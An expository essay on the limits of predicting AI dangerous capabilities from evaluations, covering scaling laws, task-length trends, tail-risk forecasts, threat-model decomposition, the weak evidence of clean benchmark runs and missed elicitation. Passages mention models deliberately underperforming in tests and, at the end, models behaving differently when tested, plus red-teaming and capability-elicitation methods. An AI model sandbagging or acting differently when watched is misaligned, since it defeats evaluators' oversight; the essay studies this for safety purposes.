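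Mechanistic models and learned predictors need different checks before doctors use them on new patients. A mechanistic model's theory should already have identified every input that matters much, so the modeller only has to check that a new patient's inputs are within the tested limits and that the error varies smoothly from one set of inputs to the next. These checks aren't enough for a learned predictor, because its list of inputs may be incomplete. If a quantity that affects the outcome hardly varied in the training data, for example, training may find no correlation and leave it out. The predictor can then be wrong about a patient for whom that quantity is unusual, even if every listed input is well inside the tested range.

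Suppose a program learned drop times from thousands of falling balls, all dropped at sea level. Air density would have been almost constant, so nothing in the data would lead the program to use it. On a high plateau, the program would predict the sea-level time for a familiar ball and height, without warning. The equation for air resistance, however, includes air density whether or not anyone varied it in the tests.

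AI prediction rules can have silent inputs too. Token budget was a silent input in any test suite that used the same cap for every run. Communication between agents was another until the attack on Hugging Face, because the evaluators intended each agent to work alone.

Aldieri and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, which the US Food and Drug Administration had already suggested, is to certify a predictor only for cases like those in its test sets, and to widen its use as more varied test sets become available. The second is a safety layer that compares each new patient with the people in the training and test data, and withholds the prediction or warns the doctor if the patient seems to fall outside that group. The safety layer requires a lot of extra data collection, because even if the predictor uses only five quantities out of twenty, someone has to record all twenty for every patient.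 Similarly, an AI developer would have to record budgets, tools, user skill and contact between agents in every test, even if the prediction rule doesn't use all of them. Both remedies restrict a predictor to its tested range and don't make it safe to use outside that range.

### Scaling laws and forecasts of test scores

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Scaling laws describe the first stage. A common form is

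loss = L₀ + a ÷ Cᵇ

where C is the amount of computing used for training, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computing gets below, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to small models. If b were 0.05, ten times as much computing would remove about 11 percent of the loss above the floor.

These laws have passed demanding tests. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast its loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast the share of coding problems GPT-4 would solve in a test set, excluding the hardest ones, from models that used at most a thousandth. Both forecasts were close. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how such regularity let regulators roughly estimate a new model's capabilities from the resources used to build it.

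The forecasts assume that the training recipe stays the same, but it changed in 2024. According to the research group Epoch AI, new techniques around September made reinforcement learning so effective that a model could perform equally well with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning had been nearly "silent", to use the consensus statement's term, in the data behind the scaling laws.

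Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows how much this matters. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was replying to a proposal from OpenAI that companies use loss to set common limits on development. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

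| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower score than o1 or o3, so a forecast from loss alone would have ranked the models incorrectly.

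Loss has also become harder to forecast from past trends. OpenAI has published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord the worry that some of the break could be an artefact of the small sample. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

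Yudkowsky's point is the more serious one for dangerous capabilities. Even with a perfect forecast of loss, researchers need a second rule to predict from it whether a model can, for example, design a pathogen. They can fit that rule to smaller models' scores on coding problems, but they have no scores to fit for a project that no model has ever completed.

### Putting tasks and models on one scale

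Exam designers have long had to compare students who took different papers. Their solution, item-response theory, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability p of success depends only on the gap between the two:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A gap of 2 gives a success rate of 88 percent, a gap of 0 gives 50 percent, and a gap of −2 gives 12 percent.

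The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea to AI. It combines many benchmarks into one score per model, even if no model has taken them all, as described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic's index is a version of it. An evaluator can use a model's ability, estimated from some benchmarks, to predict its results on others, which is at least a small extrapolation. The prediction assumes that one number is enough to describe a model, so that whatever makes it better at mathematics also makes it better at everything else, in a fixed proportion.

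That assumption became harder to defend when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that the pace of progress changed on three of the four measures it examined. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, progress continued along a single straight line. This benchmark allows five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have concentrated on such restricted conditions. If so, using the other three measures to forecast progress on WeirdML would have given predictions that were too high, and the reverse would have given predictions that were too low.

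The trend in the index also depends on the company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes but arrived at different times. Someone extending Anthropic's earlier trend would have seen no sign of the change in Anthropic's own data, though OpenAI's data might have been a hint.

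The formula can estimate how hard a dangerous task is only if some AI systems succeed at it and others fail. When every system fails, which is when a developer reports a clean pass, a difficulty of 10 fits the results about as well as a difficulty of 100, so the formula can't predict whether the next system will succeed. A scale like this is therefore most informative about dangerous tasks that some systems can already do.

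### Trends in the length of task

METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), replaced abstract difficulty with something easier to picture, the time a person needs. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human working time of the tasks that it completes half the time. For each model, METR fitted

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time. Every doubling of t therefore reduces the log-odds of success by the same amount, β, and the horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero.

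Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line in log₂ of task length. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They then fitted the curve to four fifths of the task families and predicted results for the rest. It did better than the straight line on all twelve measures they used, but the held-out tasks were not longer than those used for fitting.

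The longest tasks in that set take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should continue the pattern. An invented example shows what is at stake. Take a model with a horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.6, and ask how often it would complete a 400-hour project:

| How difficulty grows beyond 40 hours | Chance of completing a 400-hour project |
|---|---|
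| Twice as fast as before | 2% |
| As before | 12% |
| Not at all | 50% |

All three theories fit the same results on shorter tasks, but a developer would want to know which one is right before deciding whether a months-long weapons project is beyond a model's abilities.

The measurements are also less exact than they appear on the chart. For 29 percent of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get valid timings. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that shifts every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged but still distorts comparisons with a fixed danger threshold.

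Horizons have grown very steadily, but the rate has changed. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months, and noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that put the doubling time for models since 2024 at about three and a half months. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and the leading models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

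These figures allow a rough test. Extending the seven-month trend from March 2025 to November 2026 would have predicted about sevenfold growth in horizons. At a steady 3.6 months per doubling, they would have grown about 47-fold, so the forecast was too low by a factor of six or seven, and underestimating capability growth is the more dangerous error in a safety decision.

Extending the time-horizon trend to a different kind of work has produced overestimates. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use in their own research. At 80 percent success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks that a program can score. METR's new results are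 consistent with this. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The ratios of 33 and 41 probably exaggerate the gap. If a fifth of the requests in a real workplace were impossible or badly explained, no system could reach 80 percent at any task length. The ratios also describe ordinary use, while a dangerous-capability prediction concerns the best a determined user could do. Still, the ratios are large, and measured discrepancies between a benchmark-based rule and real work are rare.

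Whether human time predicts AI success depends on the field. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which it predicted success poorly for questions about videos and for a broad range of economically important tasks. Among dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity has the best coverage because AISI measures horizons for cyber tasks directly. Much biological work takes place in a laboratory, where waiting for cells to grow adds human time without making the task harder for an AI system.

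### Forecasting the worst of many attempts

A company may test a model with a thousand harmful questions and then release it to users who ask millions. Even if the questions are of the same kind, the larger set will contain worse ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much worse they will be.

Their method starts by measuring each question's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it will contain the harmful behaviour. A question that fails a hundred times in a row may still have a p of 0.001, and this carries more information than a simple "refused". They convert p to a score,

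ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set:

log(share of questions scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

To forecast the worst question out of n, they find the score at which the share is 1/n and convert it back to a probability. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p by the same fraction. In an invented case where the fraction is three quarters, the forecasts would look like this:

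| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.05 |

The straight line has some basis in extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate flood risk. The theory shows that under fairly general conditions the largest values in a sample follow one of only three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, which produces the line. They had reasons to expect it here, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it is the right one of the three, or that a thousand questions are enough for it to appear.

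This is the only candidate with a published extrapolation test on dangerous information itself. The researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to 100 to 1,000 of these questions and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical method. Yet 72 percent were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

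Most of these tests used the probability of a specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. A smaller experiment checked full answers for key information. There, the method forecast whether the worst question would succeed more than half the time, and it was correct in 75 percent of cases.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to ask how likely it is that at least one question will be worse than some limit τ. For n independent questions,

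chance of exceeding τ = 1 − (share of questions at or below τ)ⁿ

If one question in 10,000 exceeds the limit, a deployment with 5,000 questions has about a 39 percent chance of including one. The paper tests its forecasts on 7,725 questions (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each), using 30 percent for evaluation and 70 percent for deployment. The deployment set is little more than twice the size of the evaluation set, so the paper extrapolates much less far than Jones and colleagues tried to.

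All these forecasts assume that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution, so they can cover far more questions than were tested, but only questions of the same kind. Jones and colleagues say that they didn't study shifts between the two distributions, and that real attackers may adapt to the model.

The method could still help evaluators estimate a model's maximum capability. If they replaced the questions with randomly chosen strategies for, say, attacking a network, they could forecast how well the best of many untried strategies would work. The forecast would cover a user who tries more strategies of the kind the evaluators sampled, but not one who invents a new kind or buys a tool the evaluators didn't have, because that user's strategies would come from a different distribution.

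### Splitting a harm into necessary steps

The remaining candidate begins with the harm instead of the data. A threat model describes how someone could cause it, step by step, and evaluators then test whether the AI system helps with each one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of a simulated biological attack in which novices attempt a core sequence of steps with and without a model. In cybersecurity, AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete them all, according to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*

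If every step is necessary, the chance of completing the whole attack is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where each p is the chance of completing a step after completing the ones before it. This product is very sensitive to small improvements. Suppose that all 32 steps have the same probability:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
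| 99% | 72% |

A model that completes 90 percent of steps would probably fail all ten of its attempts at the whole attack. If it could notice each failure and retry that step once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step would rise to 99 percent and it would usually complete the attack. A low score on the complete task is therefore weak evidence that the next version, or a better scaffold, will also fail, and scores on the separate steps give earlier warning.

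For ruling out a danger, a simpler formula is more useful:

P ≤ the smallest of the p's

Nobody can complete a project more often than they complete its hardest necessary step. This follows from the meaning of "necessary", so it holds whether or not the steps are independent, however many there are and however large the token budget is. If there are several routes to the same harm, the total chance is at most the sum of the bounds for each route. With three routes, each containing a necessary step that succeeds at most 1 percent of the time, the total is at most 3 percent.

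This is the structure Oliver and colleagues recommend for physical models. The inequality is the trusted theory, and the measured chance of success at each step is the embedded model. A threat model also contains the kind of explicit causal knowledge Aldieri and colleagues ask for, such as the fact that someone who wants to use a pathogen has to obtain it first, whatever AI system is helping.

The weak point is the list of necessary steps, because attackers can hire an expert for the difficult part, buy a finished component or choose a route that the threat model leaves out. Similarly, in one browser test, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used another. A step may also be necessary only for certain users. In the trial with 153 novices, few people completed the laboratory workflow with or without a model, which suggests that manual skill was a bottleneck for beginners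 in 2025. A trained biologist wouldn't face that bottleneck, and a novice who can pay a contract laboratory might also avoid it.

No published test seems to measure how well such decompositions predict in unfamiliar conditions, so their error is unknown. Evaluators could run such a test safely in cybersecurity. They could measure each step of an attack on one simulated network separately, use the results to forecast complete attacks on a larger network built from similar steps, and then run those attacks. If the forecast was too low, the agents probably found a route missing from the decomposition, and evaluators could identify it from the logs.

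### Whether an empirical regularity is good enough

Engineers also make predictions without a fundamental theory. They measure a ball's friction coefficient, and most of their formulas for turbulence and for when metal tears are empirical. The correction that worked for the new car in the pothole test was a ratio measured on an older car. By this standard, several of the regularities above look respectable. Scaling laws have held over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing, and horizons have kept growing exponentially through several generations of models. Inaccurate predictions can also be useful. If a dangerous project is a thousand times beyond a model's reach, a tenfold forecasting error doesn't change the decision.

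This argument is good when the margin really is that large, but margins can shrink quickly. For the invented model with a 40-hour horizon, a project that would take one person 6,000 hours, or about three years, is 150 times longer than the horizon. AISI's estimates for cyber tasks rose about sevenfold when the token budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million, so a larger budget alone might reduce that factor to about 20. Even without a larger budget, the formula gives a 1.3 percent chance of success per attempt, and a hundred independent attempts would have a 73 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system repeated the same task, all its runs had the same result in 83 percent of cases, compared with the 60 percent that independence would imply. The chance of at least one success would therefore be lower than 73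 percent, but nobody has measured how much lower for a project of this length.

The comparison with engineering also omits that engineers use each empirical formula only within its tested range and extrapolate only the trusted theory around it. The candidate theories of AI capabilities differ in whether they let evaluators separate the two in a similar way.

| Candidate | What a prediction takes beyond the data | What has to stay the same |
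|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | The amount of training computing | The training recipe |
| Latent-ability models | The set of tasks | The balance of a model's strengths |
| Task-length trends | The length of task and the date | How quickly difficulty grows with length |
| Extreme-value forecasts | The number of attempts | The kind of attempt |
| Necessary steps | The combination of steps | The available routes to the harm |

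In the first three rows, the prediction rests entirely on an empirical formula, so applying it to a more demanding case means extrapolating beyond the data it was fitted to. These regularities are still useful for deciding when to test again. For instance, a doubling time of 3.6 months suggests that a clean result on a task slightly beyond a model's reach will soon be out of date for its successors. They are much less suitable as a reason to leave out a safeguard.

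Extreme-value forecasts are better supported, because a theorem justifies extrapolating from few attempts to many and Jones and colleagues measured the forecasts' errors on dangerous material. The forecasts may be less accurate when real attempts differ from those tested, but a developer can reduce this problem by collecting questions from real attackers after release.

The necessary-steps approach is the closest to what engineers do, provided that evaluators measure each step under conditions at least as favourable as an attacker would have. The other regularities could then have a smaller role, in estimating success at individual steps. For one step of a network attack, evaluators could measure how success rises with the token budget, up to the largest budget they think an attacker would pay for, and use an extreme-value forecast to account for the number of attempts. They would apply each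 formula only within its range and use the inequality to extrapolate. Cybersecurity evaluators already have much of the data for this, but in biology, the step most likely to stop a skilled team may be too dangerous for evaluators to let anyone attempt.

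## How much a clean result rules out

The necessary-steps approach relies on measured success rates, and models often fail every attempt at a dangerous step. These failures support a prediction of safety only if the model would probably have succeeded at least once had the prediction been false, just as a silent smoke alarm is good evidence that there is no fire only if the alarm works.

### Zero harmful outputs in n trials

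Suppose evaluators send a model n dangerous requests and get no harmful answers. If each request has the same probability p of producing one, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. At any higher rate, a clean result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring.

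AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A run with no harmful answers is consistent with a harmful-answer rate of up to about 0.58 percent. At that rate, ten million requests of the same kind would produce about 58,000 harmful answers. The test can't distinguish that rate from a true rate of zero.

### The likelihood ratio

A decision-maker usually has some belief about the rate before the test. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. For a clean result and two possible rates, a higher one p₁ and a lower one p₀, this is

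likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the higher rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the chance of a clean result is 59 percent under the higher rate and 77 percent under the lower one, so the ratio is 0.77. Someone who gave the higher rate a 10 percent probability before the test started with odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 0.77 gives 0.086, which is a probability of about 8 percent.

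The same 520 prompts are much more informative about common harms:

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief in the higher rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 against 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 7.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 0.97 | 9.8% |

Comparing the higher rate with zero instead of half that rate makes a clean result only slightly more informative. In the middle row, the ratio would be 0.59 and the belief would fall to about 6 percent.

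### Which harms a benchmark can detect

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, used this ratio to work out what benchmarks of different sizes can establish. If the lower rate is half the higher one, the number of prompts needed to reach a likelihood ratio of τ is about

n ≈ −2 ln τ ÷ p₁

With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1 in 72,000. Halving the odds is a weak standard. Suppose a regulator considers the two rates equally likely beforehand and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator would then need a clean result to cut the odds to one hundredth. That takes 915 prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000, and more than 900,000 if it is 1 in 100,000.

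Kaur compared these requirements with eight evaluation suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. On seven of them, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, meeting that standard requires 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight has. A model with that rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 59 percent of the time. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

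The audit is narrow, because it uses only the number of prompts in each suite and assumes the harm rates. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges all this. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security firm that might benefit if developers lost confidence in standard benchmarks, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

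For a harmful-output rate of 1 in 100, Kaur calculates that a clean run on 520 prompts is 1.4 times as strong evidence as a single harmful output. But a model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs on average, so seeing only one also favours a lower rate, just as a clean run does. Kaur separately treats the question of whether a model can do something at all, where one reproducible success shows that it can.

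### Trials that are not independent

These formulas assume independent trials, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.58 percent to roughly 2 percent.

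Published results often leave out what readers need for this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which matters because users receive individual responses.

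Counting trials is even harder when testers adapt. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without knowing what the first expert learned.

The test prompts also have to resemble the requests the model will receive. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. Most of those users weren't attackers, however. Comparing the benchmarks with real attacks would be more important, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

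### Procedures that separate safe models from unsafe ones

Adding prompts isn't the only way to make a clean result more informative. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure draws harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If the procedure finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

Three invented procedures, each with the same success rate against unsafe models, give very different evidence:

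| Success against an unsafe model | Success against an acceptable model | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief that the model is unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

The graders in the last procedure might count ordinary textbook facts as dangerous help. The procedure would then succeed against almost every model, so an occasional failure would not help identify which kind of model was tested. By contrast, a single run of the first procedure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 benchmark prompts when the rates being compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

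To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, which is a model they know has the dangerous capability. They run the procedure on this model and measure how often it detects the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them.

If the test requires the model to carry out the dangerous task itself, q₀ is close to zero, because a model without the capability can't succeed. The likelihood ratio is then about 1 − q₁, so the value of a clean result depends almost entirely on how likely the evaluators were to find the capability if it was there.

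### Ten thousand weak attempts

For predictions about a model's maximum capability, the number of trials is usually the smaller problem. Repeating a test doesn't help if every attempt has the same flaw. Suppose that the model has the capability, but there is a probability b that the evaluators' set-up can't draw it out at all, perhaps because a tool is missing. Otherwise, each attempt succeeds with probability s. The chance that all n attempts fail is

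b + (1 − b)(1 − s)ⁿ

As n grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving the first unchanged. If b is 30 percent and s is 1 percent (both invented values), and the initial probability that the model has the capability is 10 percent, a hundred failures reduce that probability to 5.8 percent. A thousand reduce it to 3.2 percent, and ten thousand leave it at 3.2 percent.

By the 3/n rule, ten thousand attempts without a success put the success rate below 0.03 percent. This bound holds for the set-up tested, but not for a user with a better one. Extreme-value forecasts have the same limitation, since they predict the results of more attempts of the same kind. Evaluators could learn more from a few attempts by a second team with different methods than from another ten thousand by the first.

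### How often evaluators have missed a capability

Nobody has measured b in general, but several experiments show that it isn't negligible. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two early cases. Meta reported success rates of 5 and 24 percent on two kinds of memory attack in its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, and Google's Project Zero then raised these to 100 and 76 percent with straightforward changes to the agent. On InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles for high school students, the reported success rate rose from 40 to 92 percent after five weeks of work on elicitation. The 40 percent figure comes from a 2023 paper and the 92 percent figure from GPT-4o, released in 2024, so a newer model probably explains part of that gain.

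Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, then themselves underestimated AI agents. For a public hacking contest in March 2025, they chose 20 challenges so that their own agent would solve about half. It solved 14, and four of the seven agents in the contest solved 19. One of those four was an off-the-shelf coding agent with a new prompt, and one participant designed another in 17 hours. The agents may have used different models, so elicitation may not account for the whole difference.

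In a second contest that month, the same off-the-shelf agent solved only 5 of 62 challenges, while the best entrant solved 20. About two thirds of the challenges required interacting with external machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to do, and more attempts would not have fixed that.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed, using an open-weight Qwen model that solved 58 percent of 36 InterCode puzzles on a single attempt. They then allowed eight hours of computing on one advanced chip, costing less than $36, to improve its score without help from people or stronger models. The best method raised the score to over 80 percent.

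In that method, the model read its last failed attempt and rewrote its instructions before trying again, which worked better than repeating the same prompt. Fine-tuning the model on just 33 of its own successful attempts at other puzzles also helped. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and none had tried either method. Some of the gain came from allowing retries, which a real attacker may not get if, for example, a login page locks after several wrong passwords.

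Those experiments used models that are now weak, but newer ones show similar gaps. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing published research from its code and data. GPT-5.4 scored 51 percent in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 95 percent in OpenAI's Codex. CORE-Agent worked well for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 100 percent in it. Evaluators using Opus as a positive control would have concluded that their set-up worked, and then credited GPT-5.4 with about half its actual ability. A positive control is only reliable if the set-up affects it in the same way as the model being tested.

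It isn't clear whether this problem shrinks as models improve. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* predicted in advance that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the largest effect, the 28-point difference, was for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points, which is smaller than the gap for the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

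Even the best available scaffold can miss some of a model's capabilities. *ReCreate* (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on a set of software problems. The model solved 184 problems across all five scaffolds, but 147 in the best one alone. Some of the difference is probably luck, since five runs in the same scaffold would also solve more problems than one.

Human testers don't necessarily do better than automated ones. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied people using AI at a live hacking contest and found that poor prompting often limited them more than the model's reasoning did. Agents that wrote their own prompts outperformed most of the human teams and came second overall.

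Sometimes the tasks are at fault. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark. They started by looking for tasks that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones, which is a useful warning sign. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts from 21 to 40 percent.

These cases don't show how often evaluators miss a capability, because people are more likely to publish a dramatic improvement than a failed attempt at one. A fair estimate would require several teams to test the same models independently and report every result.

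### When fine-tuning changes a clean result

OpenAI's gpt-oss originally scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that after fine-tuning, the model exceeded the approximate expert score of 20 percent. The original zero therefore reflected the model's refusals and gave no evidence about its knowledge.

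The same effort achieved very little in cybersecurity. Fine-tuning raised scores on professional-level puzzles only within the margin of error, and every version scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI also trained the model on a stronger model's successful attempts and had it choose among several possible actions at each step, but neither method added more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and most of its mistakes were general ones like managing time badly or giving up too soon.

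A low score after this much effort makes a large b less plausible, but it doesn't show that b is zero. OpenAI says that more elaborate scaffolds, specialised hacking software or further pretraining might have raised the scores.

When fine-tuning does raise a score, it may have revealed a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions of the two. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a practical test, which limits how much of the model can change during training. Google's Gemma 3 already had a known tendency to express distress, and training 5 percent of the adjustable parameters brought this out about as well as training all of them. Teaching it to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence,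 required training at least 25 percent.

These are habits rather than skills, so the method may not work for dangerous capabilities. If it does, it would be most useful for models that people can use only through a company's interface, where users might find a hidden capability with a clever prompt but can't freely retrain the model. Someone who has the weights can also retrain it.

### Sensitivity to what the prediction depends on

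Oliver and colleagues require the observed quantities to be sensitive to whatever the prediction depends on. The likelihood ratio measures this sensitivity, and is close to 1 when a capable model and an incapable one would get about the same score. If the test set-up lacked a necessary tool, the score would be zero however many times evaluators ran the test, whether a determined user's best result was harmless or catastrophic.

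*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore says that elicitation should match the effort a motivated bad actor would make. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as having a red team stand in for the user. It separately considers the possibility that something in deployment brings out behaviour the model didn't show in testing, for instance because it had deliberately underperformed. Neither standard specifies when evaluators can stop. The Google DeepMind paper says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and how much effort is appropriate remains an open question.

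GPT-6 Astra's four results below OpenAI's Critical thresholds illustrate how much depends on these unknowns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with Critical capability would have a 30 percent chance of passing each test, while any other model would always pass. If the tests miss the capability for unrelated reasons, all four would miss it 0.8 percent of the time, and a 10 percent prior probability that the model is Critical would fall to about 0.1 percent. If they would all miss it for the same reason, such as weak elicitation, four passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability falls only to 3.2 percent. OpenAI's system card doesn't estimate the chance that a Critical model would pass a test, or how far the tests share weaknesses.

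## Models that behave differently when tested

A damper obeys the same law whether or not a sensor is attached to it. Instruments sometimes disturb what they measure, as when a cold thermometer cools a small sample, but the disturbance follows known physics and engineers can correct for it. Suppose instead that a damper contained a hidden mechanism that stiffened it whenever someone attached a sensor. Engineers would be measuring the stiffened damper to predict how it behaves without the sensor, and repeating the test with heavier masses and better instruments would not reveal any inconsistency.

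An AI model that can recognise a test could cause the same problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the difference as

evaluation differential = P_T − P_D

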